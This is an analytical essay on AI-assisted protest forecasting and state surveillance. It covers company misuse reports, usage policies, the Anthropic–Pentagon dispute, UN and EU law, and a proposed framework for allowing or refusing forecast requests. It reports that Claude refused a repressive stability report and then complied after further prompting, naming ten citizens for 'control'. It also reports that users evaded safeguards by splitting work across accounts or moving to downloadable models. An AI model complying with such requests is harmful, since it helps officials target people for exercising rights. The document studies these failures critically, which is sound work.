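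It is hard to measure how well intimidation works. Chernyshov handed out anti-war badges after his first detentions, and Zhang still travels to Beijing, but both were unusually committed. People who quietly gave up would rarely appear in news reports. Arrests at Russian protests fell by about two-thirds in 2025, according to OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026). Fear of the cameras may have contributed, but the average sentence in political cases had also risen from six to eight years since 2021.

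An inaccurate system can also give police a pretext for detaining people. On 12 June 2022, a public holiday, police in the Moscow metro detained Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist who told the International Press Institute (IPI) that he had not taken part in any recent protest. The officers knew only that the system had flagged him. An alert like this lets an officer detain someone he has no reason of his own to suspect, and it gives the detainee nothing specific to deny. When detainees sued, Moscow's transport department refused to disclose the legal status of the people on the system's lists. In every case known to OVD-Info by August 2023, the court of first instance upheld the detention.

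A state willing to detain people indiscriminately doesn't need a pretext from software. On 7 November 2026, Moscow police drove ten vans to a park in the Kitai-Gorod neighbourhood and detained an estimated 150 to 200 people, most of them young and some of them minors. Police called the raid a "preventive measure", according to Meduza's *Moscow police call a weekend sweep of hundreds of young people* (2026), and witnesses said officers were taking "anyone and everyone". An inaccurate forecast could make the most difference in a country with functioning courts, where a judge or journalist might demand grounds for an arrest and officials could present a score from a well-known AI model as neutral evidence.

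## What AI companies have found on their services and what their rules forbid

Patents that name GPT or Llama show what officials and contractors would like to do with AI, but the companies that run AI assistants have better evidence of what people attempt, because they can read what users type. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published accounts of surveillance work by users who appeared to be working for governments. Few of these users asked for a protest forecast, and most wanted help building or selling a system, or with related reading and writing.

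### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Their users were promoting a product they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. They said it read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. They used ChatGPT to draft sales pitches for the product and to proofread claims that the findings had reached Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and sales material is often exaggerated.

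Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code that apparently ran the product. OpenAI saw no sign that the product used OpenAI's models for the monitoring. The model mentioned most often in the code was a small version of Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1. Users in the group also had ChatGPT translate and analyse screenshots of English documents, including announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

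The users called their product a public opinion tool, but it would have forecast protests. It resembles the planned-protest model in EMBERS, which turned public announcements into warnings.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes more users with apparent links to the Chinese government. One wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the police considered high-risk. The model would predict little, since a booking already gives the traveller's destination. Another user asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' identities.

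OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is mostly about fake social media comments, but it includes the closest case to the ministry's question about fuel protests. Users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system asked for "public opinion risk assessments" on protests, petitioning and crowd movements in Shanghai. They also asked for them on school bullying and traffic enforcement, so they may have been as worried about online anger as about crowds. OpenAI does not say whether any assessment included a date or a probability.

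The users of the same accounts asked ChatGPT for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk notifications. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but offered no ideas for collecting it.

### What Anthropic found

The surveillance cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) go further, because some users had Claude do the daily work of a security office. The cases most relevant to protest involve what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance", the suppression of unrest and dissent. Anthropic banned accounts that it linked to a city's cyber police, a police academy and a local state security bureau.

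The cyber police used Claude to collect posts automatically, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. The state security bureau used it to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the method into a manual. The bureau also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic classes this request as scouting ahead of an operation, but does not report that one followed.

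When the user linked to the police academy asked for a weekly stability report, Claude refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The types of control included stopping people from petitioning, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. According to Anthropic, the people behind these operations identified citizens who were likely to file official complaints so that officials could intercept them beforehand. This is the clearest case from either company of forecasting what individuals will do in order to repress them preemptively. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people.

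In other cases, Claude mainly replaced programmers or analysts. One Iranian security unit used it to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition accounts. A linked unit used it to build a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant designed the system to write a dossier on any phone number without requiring an order.

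### Why so few forecasts?

The table summarises the main cases.

| Case | What the assistant did | Closest thing to a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Review | Sales pitches, debugging, translation | Finding public calls to demonstrate |
| Uyghur travel warnings | Drafting a proposal | Advance notice of journeys already booked |
| Users with public security vocabulary | Risk assessments, a system concept | Risk assessments on protests |
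| Chinese "stability maintenance" | Code, daily reports, guidance on individuals | Identifying likely petitioners |
| Iranian security units | Code, analysis of posts | None reported |
| Malian intelligence | Software design and code | None reported |

In the cases AI companies have reported, government agencies repeatedly use AI for coding, drafting and summarising. One explanation is that these agencies already know whom they distrust but lack the staff to watch them. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. According to Anthropic, a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month from one office.

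Forecasts may also be rare in the companies' reports because the companies look for and report breaches of their rules. A ministry that asks which districts are most likely to see protests next month may not be breaking any, so nobody would investigate its account. A government with its own contract may be working under different rules, and a report on misuse would not include the uses those rules permit.

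The companies publish a selection of the cases they find. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and OpenAI called its October 2025 findings a "limited snapshot". OpenAI also presents its investigations as part of a case for "democratic AI", which gives it a reason to publish Chinese cases in particular. The reports are good evidence that officials and contractors use assistants for this kind of work, but they cannot show how common it is, which countries do most of it, or how many people it has harmed.

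Even in well-documented cases, AI companies can usually see only what happened on their own services. OpenAI could see someone debugging the Peer Review code but not whether anyone ever ran it. Anthropic had only medium confidence that a government contractor was behind one Chinese monitoring operation that scored foreign news articles by political sensitivity.

### What the rules say about protest forecasts

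The usage policies of these two companies don't contain the word "protest". Whether they allow a forecast depends on their rules about surveillance, policing and profiling.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such policies. It forbids customers to "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", including by monitoring their online activities or associations, and gives "predictive policing" as an example. It also forbids using Claude to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement", such as whom to investigate, arrest or detain. Customers may not compile dossiers to intimidate or surveil people, or pick out content for a government to censor.

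These rules clearly forbid compiling a list of likely protest organisers for the police, but they are much less clear about a list of districts where protest is likely. The policy permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis" as long as nobody uses it for a forbidden purpose, and a forecast that gives each district a probability fits that description. But the policy also bans "predictive policing", a term police forces also use for software that forecasts where crime will happen without naming anyone. The policy lists predictive policing as a form of tracking a person, which suggests that the ban covers only predictions about individuals. An interior ministry's lawyer would probably read it that way, but Anthropic could reasonably disagree.

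It is harder to tell whether the rules forbid forecasts about groups. EMBERS predicted which group would protest as well as where, so a similar forecast might name the bus drivers' union. An older version of Anthropic's policy forbade gathering information on "an individual or group" to track or target them. The current ban on tracking refers to "a person", though it still covers monitoring someone's associations. A forecast that named a small union could lead police to its leaders without naming them.

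The restrictions in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, depend more on who is asking. Customers may not use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". An interior ministry that wanted a district forecast for its police would therefore need approval, even if the forecast named nobody. A finance ministry probably would not need approval to use the same forecast to plan fuel subsidies, and in many countries it could then share the forecast with the interior ministry.

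OpenAI also prohibits profiling people and classifying them by their social behaviour, which appears to rule out scoring individuals on how likely they are to protest. This rule is more useful to protesters than OpenAI's separate ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime, which applies only if the prediction rests "solely" on personal traits or profiling. A police force could argue that it had also considered a person's past arrests. And where peaceful protest is legal, predicting that someone will protest isn't predicting a crime.

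| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| District forecast for an aid agency | Not mentioned; probably allowed | Not mentioned; probably allowed |
| District forecast for an interior ministry | Not mentioned; probably allowed as aggregated analysis, unless it serves a forbidden purpose | Needs approval if it is for policing, national security or intelligence |
| Secret scores for how likely individuals are to protest | Forbidden | Forbidden without an exception |
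| Advice on which organisers to arrest | Forbidden | Needs approval; forbidden if it interferes with human rights |

The two companies treat suppression differently, as the last row shows. Anthropic bans suggesting whom to arrest, whatever the reason, and more broadly bans law enforcement applications that impair people's liberty or human rights. OpenAI prohibits using its services to interfere with people's "exercise of human rights". That should protect peaceful assembly, but someone has to decide whether a particular arrest would interfere with it. Neither company says whether its rules cover closing a square because of a forecast, which can prevent a protest just as effectively as detaining the organisers, without anyone being named or arrested.

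### Different rules for governments

Governments may be able to negotiate different terms. Anthropic's policy allows it to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to their legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. The policy does not specify which restrictions Anthropic would never relax. The table above therefore describes the rules for an ordinary customer, and an interior ministry might get its own contract with different ones.

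OpenAI also grants exceptions case by case, but it has published limits for them. Its *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI defines to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of a government's own population. They also rule out using AI to retaliate against people "for the lawful exercise of rights". US allies do not automatically qualify as partners, and OpenAI says it will also consider democratic governance, respect for human rights and how well a country's institutions oversee its agencies.

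These limits would exclude much of what the Chinese accounts were doing, but the word "retaliate" does not clearly cover preventive repression. Police who detain an organiser for calling a march are retaliating against her, but if they close the square before anyone has called a march, it is hard to say whom they have retaliated against. The word "lawful" is another weakness, because many governments make protest illegal by refusing permits.

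OpenAI expects its decisions on individual requests to build up into precedents, which it compares to common law. Courts normally publish their judgments, but OpenAI commits only to sharing its precedents within the company and announcing any resulting changes to the principles. Outsiders might never learn that it had approved protest forecasts for a particular ministry.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

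Anthropic's restrictions annoyed American law enforcement agencies before 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*. They then led to a court battle with the Pentagon. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

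Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of what followed. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. It refused, and on 3 March he declared that Claude posed a significant risk to the department's supply chain. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

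Anthropic feared that the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and argued that current technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and that its leaders accused Anthropic of trying to "personally control" the military. In the same article, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says AI tools could draw "incredibly detailed inferences about people" from data the government collects. If he is right, a lawful use of data can now be far more intrusive than when analysts had to read everything themselves, so allowing all lawful uses protects people only to the extent that the law has kept up with the technology.

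The Pentagon's case is partly about who should make such decisions, since AI companies mostly don't answer to voters and courts as elected governments do. The Pentagon also had a practical worry, which the appeals court accepted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

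Two courts have reached opposite results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, because the Pentagon used two separate legal powers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California ruled in August that one designation was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

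Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

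The dispute was not about protest forecasting. A district forecast based on news reports would probably not count as mass surveillance, and the ban on such surveillance covered only Americans, so it would not have protected protesters in other countries. But the dispute has shown other developers that a restriction can lose them business. Anthropic risked losing more than one contract, since companies that do defence work now have a reason to avoid using Claude for it.

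### Anthropic's own interest in protests

Anthropic itself also uses advance information about protests. Boguslaw, in The American Prospect, quotes a podcast in which the company's security staff describe an alert from Samdesk, a risk detection firm. An Anthropic executive was visiting a large city where activists had planned a protest. Samdesk gave about an hour's notice that the organisers had brought it forward, and the security team sent the executive to a hotel service entrance by another route.

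Boguslaw calls Anthropic's approach "pre-crime" and cites a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". On the podcast, a security manager said he wanted the team's work to become "predictive and preventative". Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July, it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracked "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch signs of escalation early.

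The Samdesk alert is one of the more defensible uses of protest information. It concerned a place and a time, the company could act on it without names, and the protest went ahead. The person-of-interest process is more troubling because it tracks individuals, although a company has good reason to track people who threaten its staff. Listing activism alongside terrorism makes it easy to confuse the two.

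A mistake can also send police to someone's home. Boguslaw cites a report in The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic told police about a user who said he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man told the newspaper he had been joking. Anthropic declined to show police the messages, so they could not judge for themselves how serious he was. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* adds that police neither arrested nor charged him. It also quotes law professor Eric Goldman, who says AI companies face liability if they fail to report a threat and a crime follows. He expects this to push them towards reporting people who pose no danger.

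This shows that a company can forbid its customers to track people without their consent while its own security staff have reasons to do something similar. None of it shows that Anthropic uses Claude to predict protests or has tried to stop one.

### What the companies can detect

A company can enforce a rule against profiling dissidents only if it can detect the profiling. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection software, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Companies also share information with each other, and information from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political influence campaign in Kenya. Users sometimes reveal who they are. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, but then repeatedly named their own institutions in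 conversation.

Openly repressive requests are the easiest to catch, but Claude did not refuse them consistently. It refused the first request for a stability report but complied with a later one. In another stability maintenance case, it complied across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic says it is using these failures to improve its safeguards and train its models.

Requests for code are harder to judge. Claude refused the Iranian units when they explicitly asked for profiling, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for software that would do the profiling. A program that collects posts and sorts them by location could serve an aid agency or a police force. A careful user can also split a project into harmless-looking pieces or spread it over several accounts. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake news with Claude rotated through 29 accounts.

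After people download a model, its developer can't see what they do with it. OpenAI could investigate the Peer Review accounts because they used ChatGPT for debugging, but when someone runs Llama on their own computer, Meta receives no record of the work and has no account to close. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes two methods that don't depend on watching users. Developers can filter harmful material out of training data, and they can train models to refuse certain requests. Filtering does little to prevent protest forecasting, which requires only ordinary news and the ability to read it. Refusal training still works after a model is downloaded, but a skilled user can often remove its effects with further training.

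Klein told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models after Anthropic's safeguards or bans made Claude too much trouble. The Malian system already ran on local models in the intelligence service's own facilities, so it stayed in use after Anthropic banned the consultant, though the ban disrupted further design work. Timing made a difference in another case, where Anthropic banned a commercial vendor in June while the vendor's platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf was still a pilot. Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages had reached real targets.

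Both the Malian system and the Peer Review product seem to have been built with a leading company's model and to have run their daily analysis on a downloadable one. If that is common, an AI company has its best chance of stopping such a system while someone is still writing the code, though that is also when the requests look most like ordinary programming.

Resellers can also hide who is using a model. Anthropic forbids unauthorised resale, including services that pass other people's requests through consumer subscriptions. OpenAI now requires platforms to get approval before giving others direct access to its models. Without such rules, a developer might see a single account sending requests from hundreds of unknown people. It could block a bad request without learning who sent it. If it banned the account, the innocent customers would lose access, and the agency behind the request would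 find another reseller.

An authorised customer can also hide the final user. A risk consultancy could ask for district forecasts every week and sell them to an interior ministry. Many such firms might make the same requests for legitimate reasons. Both companies' rules would still apply to the ministry's use, but the developer would see only the consultancy's requests.

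## Which requests to restrict and which to allow

The usage policies leave AI developers to decide many requests for protest forecasts case by case. Developers can start with international law, which limits what a government may do when it expects a protest but also gives it duties that are hard to carry out without some idea of what will happen.

### What human rights law requires of governments

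Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, recognises the right of peaceful assembly. A government may restrict the right only through law, and only when "necessary in a democratic society" for one of a few purposes, such as public safety or the rights of others. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this article in *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. Its interpretation is influential but does not bind governments as the treaty does. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

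In the committee's view, governments must do more than leave protesters alone. They may need to redirect traffic or protect marchers from counter-demonstrators. Police should have contingency plans for protests they haven't been told about, and medical care must be available where violence is likely. A forecast could help with all of this. *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights* (Voule, 2024), which Voule wrote as the UN's expert on freedom of assembly, recommends that police assess the risks before a protest.

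But a forecast is a poor reason to restrict a protest. A 90% chance that people will march gives a government no grounds to stop them, because the treaty protects marching. Even a forecast of violence is rarely enough. If the danger comes from a march's opponents, the UN Human Rights Committee requires a concrete assessment showing that the authorities could not contain it even with a large police deployment. Violence by a few marchers does not remove the others' protection, and blocking traffic does not count as violence. The committee also regards a ban as a last resort and is wary of restrictions on protest dates and of no-protest zones around official buildings.

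The rules on detention are stricter still. Police may detain people to keep them away from a protest only in the most exceptional cases, and only with proof that those people intend to commit or incite violence at that protest. The treaty also protects people travelling to a protest, and officials may not make anyone promise to stay away from future ones. Moscow's police broke several of these rules when they stopped known activists in the metro and had some of them sign such promises.

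Voule adds that police should not profile people for organising or joining earlier protests, unless there is evidence of a risk of imminent violence. A forecast that names nobody can still cause problems through the data collected to make it. The committee warns that monitoring social media to learn who takes part in protests can violate people's privacy, even though the protests are public. A developer therefore has to consider what a forecasting system collects as well as what it tells the customer.

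### The EU's ban on predicting crime

The European Union's AI Act bars police from using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban does not cover predictions about places, predictions of administrative offences, or systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, but a system that is also used for ordinary policing must comply.

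Like OpenAI's rule against predicting crimes, the ban does not apply to scores for how likely people are to join a legal protest. It may not apply to a protest that breaks permit or traffic rules either, because the offence may be administrative rather than criminal.

The Act's separate ban on "social scoring" might protect protesters better. It covers scores that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or predicted characteristics and lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a surveillance system in a refugee camp that assesses whether particular migrants might try to abscond, and says the ban may apply if the system meets the other conditions. Tianjin's scores for petitioners who might travel to Beijing are similar, so a European version could well be illegal, but nobody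 appears to have tested this reading in court.

Enforcement has barely begun. Both bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). A year after the bans began, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action. Most of the member states that the Commission consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, partly because they had little experience with it.

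The AI Act classes systems that predict individual crime but fall outside its ban as "high-risk" and sets requirements for them, such as human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records that the Council approved a delay until 2 December 2027, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. For now, European police can use these systems without meeting the requirements, though data protection law still applies. A developer that allowed everything the AI Act permits would allow much of what the UN standards oppose.

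### Flagging people who might be violent

Suppose police use software to screen a city of 1,000,000 people for those who will commit violence at a protest this year, and 100 of them will. With 90% recall, the software correctly flags 90 of the 100. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 people who will not. Its precision, the share of flagged people who will commit violence, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.

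Flagged people are still more likely than others to be violent, at about one in 112 compared with one in 10,000 overall. Police could treat each flag as a lead, but at two hours per person, investigating them all would take about 20,000 hours, or a year's work for a dozen officers. They would also be investigating thousands of harmless people. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 100, to about 0.009%.

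If police use equally accurate software to find the 20,000 people who will protest, it flags 18,000 of them and 9,800 others, so about 65% of its flags are right. The same recall and false-alarm rate that were nearly useless for finding violent people work fairly well for finding peaceful protesters, because there are so many more of them. Police who buy such software to prevent violence may find it much better at listing protesters.

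Poor accuracy is therefore a good argument against scoring people on how likely they are to commit violence, but a weaker one against scoring them on how likely they are to protest. The better argument against protest scores is that people have a right to protest, so more accurate scores would be more dangerous.

### Four places to draw the line

A developer could decide which requests to restrict based on who the customer is, what purpose the customer states, what the answer contains, or what action it will lead to, but none of these is enough alone.

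A developer usually knows which customer signed the contract, even if it cannot see what happens afterwards, so it could refuse governments with a record of repression. But preventive repression is hard to measure, and a government that relies on it might have a clean record. Elected governments also repress people, and a dictatorship's health ministry may have a good reason to ask where it will need ambulances. According to ConductAtlas, the latest version of Anthropic's policy makes clear that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry outright.

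Customers can lie about their purpose, and almost any police request can be described as public safety. An honest purpose can also change. Police might obtain a forecast to plan first aid and still have it on file when a new minister wants to stop the next march. Asking for a written purpose is still worthwhile, because it gives the developer something to check later and clear grounds to end the contract if it proves false.

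A rule against naming people in answers would stop many of the worst uses, but a commander could still use a forecast for a city to decide where to send riot police. The rule would also block some good uses. Voule recommends that police contact organisers to discuss how to help a march go well, and they need a name and a phone number to do that.

An assistant that refused to forecast peaceful protests but agreed to forecast violent ones could still help a government suppress peaceful protesters, because the violence may come from the police. EMBERS labelled each predicted protest as violent or non-violent but had no field for who would start the violence. A government could cite a forecast that its own soldiers would shoot people as a reason to ban a march.

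Whether a forecast is public or secret matters too. A published forecast lets organisers and clinics, as well as the police, prepare for the same day, but it can also help a police force whose request the developer would have refused.

The action a customer takes in response to a forecast is closest to the harm, and it is easy to judge when the customer asks for a list of people to arrest. But the developer usually sees only a request for probabilities. A single forecast may lead to several actions, some of them months later, and the customer may not have chosen any of them when it makes the request.

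These tests work better together, as in the following proposal, which is not any company's policy. A developer would refuse any request, from anyone, to plan action against peaceful protest or to score or rank people by how likely they are to protest. For other requests, it would require stronger safeguards for more detailed forecasts and for customers with more power to close streets or arrest people. It would also check that customers kept to their stated purpose.

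### Eight requests

The table applies this approach to eight requests. The decisions are judgements based on the evidence and the UN standards, and neither the UN nor any AI company has endorsed them.

| Request | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly forecast of violence by province, for an aid agency | Allow | Too coarse for policing a march, and a false alarm mostly wastes money |
| Test of a forecasting method on past protests, for a researcher | Allow | The protests are over, and the results help others judge such systems |
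| Crowd-safety plan for an announced march, for city police | Allow | The state has a duty to protect marchers |
| Districts where a fuel price rise would cause most anger, for a finance ministry | Allow with conditions | It could lead to compensation, but other ministries could use it |
| Risk of riot damage by city, for an insurer | Allow with conditions | The insurer needs places, but its data may identify people |
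| Weekly protest forecast by district, for an interior ministry | Allow only with strict conditions | Police could use it to protect marches or to prevent them |
| Ranking of likely protest organisers, for police | Refuse | It targets people for exercising a right |
| List of squares to close before an anniversary, for a city government | Refuse | Its purpose is to prevent peaceful protest |

Every one of these requests has a harder version.

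An aid agency might ask which roads families will take when they flee, so that it knows where to put water and clinics. But an armed group could use the same answer to intercept the families. The assistant could instead estimate how many people will arrive in each district and leave predicting their routes to staff who know the area.

**The researcher** might want to know which social media accounts persuade others to protest. EMBERS measured this, and its Twitter models identified protest leaders in Venezuela, which Muthiah and colleagues count among the system's successes. A researcher doesn't need account names to study how calls to protest spread, so the assistant should work with data that has the names removed.

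City police might ask where to put barriers to stop a march from reaching parliament. The assistant would use the same map and crowd estimates as for a safety plan. The UN Human Rights Committee expects governments to let protesters gather, as far as possible, within sight and sound of the people they want to reach. The assistant should therefore help with barriers that prevent crushing or keep a lane open for ambulances, but not with barriers meant to keep the march out of view.

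The finance ministry has a good case for a forecast. In February 2015, Colombian truckers protested for about a month over freight rates and fuel prices, at an estimated cost of $300 million. Muthiah and colleagues report that EMBERS forecast the start accurately, so a ministry with that forecast would have had a strong reason to negotiate early. The request is harder to judge if the ministry wants a paper for the whole cabinet that includes a section on security measures. The assistant could write about prices and compensation and decline the security section. The interior minister would still see which districts were angriest, so the forecast should describe grievances without naming the unions behind them.

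The insurer might belong to the state, like South Africa's SASRIA, and the police might ask it to share its forecasts. Its contract with the developer should forbid sharing them with the police unless lives are in immediate danger. The contract should also require the insurer to delete the posts it collects once it has calculated each city's risk.

**The interior ministry** should get a weekly forecast only if courts can overturn its decisions in time and it accepts the conditions below. Many ministries would fail this test. The hardest case is an elected government that wants secret daily forecasts after deadly riots, because publishing them might draw rioters to the places listed. A developer could reasonably agree to forecast violence for a few weeks if the forecasts were published afterwards and the ministry could not extend the end date by itself.

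**Police don't need to rank organisers** in order to talk to them, even if they give that as their reason for requesting a ranking. If a group has announced a march, the assistant can find the contact details the group has published. Voule advises police not to keep contacting organisers who decline to talk. If someone has threatened to shoot marchers, police should investigate that threat, which doesn't require a list of everyone who might organise a protest.

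A city government might ask for help with a protest whose route includes a bridge that cannot safely hold the expected crowd. The committee accepts limits on numbers for this reason. If the city would also close the bridge for a concert of the same size, the assistant could calculate the bridge's capacity and suggest somewhere nearby where the protest could go ahead.

### Conditions and whether anyone has tried them

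**Aggregation** means giving forecasts only for large areas or long periods. VIEWS and the other conflict forecasting systems already do this. Suppose a district has a 60% chance of at least one protest in a 30-day month. If protest is equally likely every day and the days are independent, the chance on any particular day is about 3%. A regime that closes a square only when protest is more than 30% likely would have no reason to close it on any of those days. An aid agency or finance ministry could still plan around the 60%.

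Aggregation gives less protection if the government knows which day is likely to matter, such as the day it will announce a price rise. But it has a practical advantage over the other conditions, because the developer can build it into the model's answers and does not have to trust the customer.

**Publication** is also common for forecasts of armed conflict. It lets outsiders measure accuracy and gives organisers the same warning as the police. None of the police forces discussed so far is known to publish its protest forecasts. If one did, some people might stay at home out of fear. Publishing a month later would avoid this and still let outsiders check the forecasts, but would not help organisers prepare.

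**A named response plan** is a written list of what the customer will do at each level of risk, agreed before it sees any forecast. Humanitarian agencies have used such plans for storms, as the UN has for typhoons in the Philippines. Police might agree to add first-aid posts and call the organisers when the risk is high, and to rule out closures and preventive arrests. There is no published example of police agreeing to such a plan for protest forecasts. They could break it, but an auditor could check their actions against it.

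**Independent audit** has a mixed record. MITRE scored the accuracy of EMBERS but not what officials did with its warnings. In the Netherlands, the probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to assess the risk of reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. It also relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The audit led the justice ministry to tell the service to fix OxRec or stop using it, but only after the service had used it on a large scale.

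Voule recommends testing new technology independently before police use it at protests. AI assistants have not passed such a test for forecasting, since no published study measures how well they predict where protests will start.

An audit of accuracy would not be enough, because a forecast that led police to prevent a protest would look like a false alarm. An auditor could instead have the developer withhold forecasts from randomly chosen districts, then compare arrests, closures and injuries there with those in districts whose police received forecasts. Such a trial would provide evidence that no study of repression has yet had. It would also expose people to the risk it was meant to measure, so it would be defensible only where courts could quickly correct abuses.

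**Records of use** would show who saw a forecast and what they did next. The audit trail in EMBERS instead recorded the messages behind each warning, which could expose the people who wrote them. Voule recommends keeping auditable records of decisions about digital technology and, by default, not keeping most other data about a protest. Customers should therefore keep records of their decisions and delete the messages. An auditor could then check how officials responded to a warning, but would find it harder to check whether the warning had been reasonable.

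### Objections to restricting forecasts

Restrictions can hurt the people they are meant to protect. An assistant that refuses every request containing the words "protest" and "names" would be useless to a journalist covering a march or a group compiling a list of detained protesters. OVD-Info needed that kind of information to document the arrests in Moscow's metro. A good rule would restrict forecasts of what individuals will do and plans to stop them, but allow people to record what governments have already done. Some refusals would still be wrong, so developers should give researchers and aid workers a quick way to appeal.

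Another objection is that a government that is refused help will use a different model. This is often true, and the government may not need a model to forecast an advertised march. Refusing to help build a system that profiles organisers is more useful than refusing such a forecast, because many police forces lack the programmers or analysts to build one themselves. The UN Human Rights Committee also holds that businesses have their own responsibility to respect the right of assembly, and a company keeps that responsibility even if a competitor might accept the work.

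The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a harder objection, that private companies should not overrule elected governments. A refusal by one of a few leading developers can have the effect of a law that nobody voted for. An opinion article on SiliconANGLE (2025) defended Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance uses, arguing that police need grounds to investigate someone, while mass profiling treats everyone as a potential suspect.

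Elections are also a weak check on preventive repression, because voters may never learn about a protest that did not happen. Foreign pressure may not make up for this, since Andirin and colleagues found that new sanctions tend to follow suppression rather than preventive repression. A developer should therefore give more weight to an independent court's decision than to a ministry's assurance that its plans are lawful. The developer should also publish its rules so that voters and legislators can challenge them.

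Police have a duty to keep marchers safe, and a developer that refused to help estimate the size of a crowd could contribute to a fatal crush. But for most safety work, police need to know the route, the likely numbers and whether anyone has threatened the march, and rarely who might organise the next one. More warning does not always make marchers safer. Voule points out that sending heavily equipped officers in advance can frighten people away and sometimes raise tension.

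### The objection to allowing any forecast

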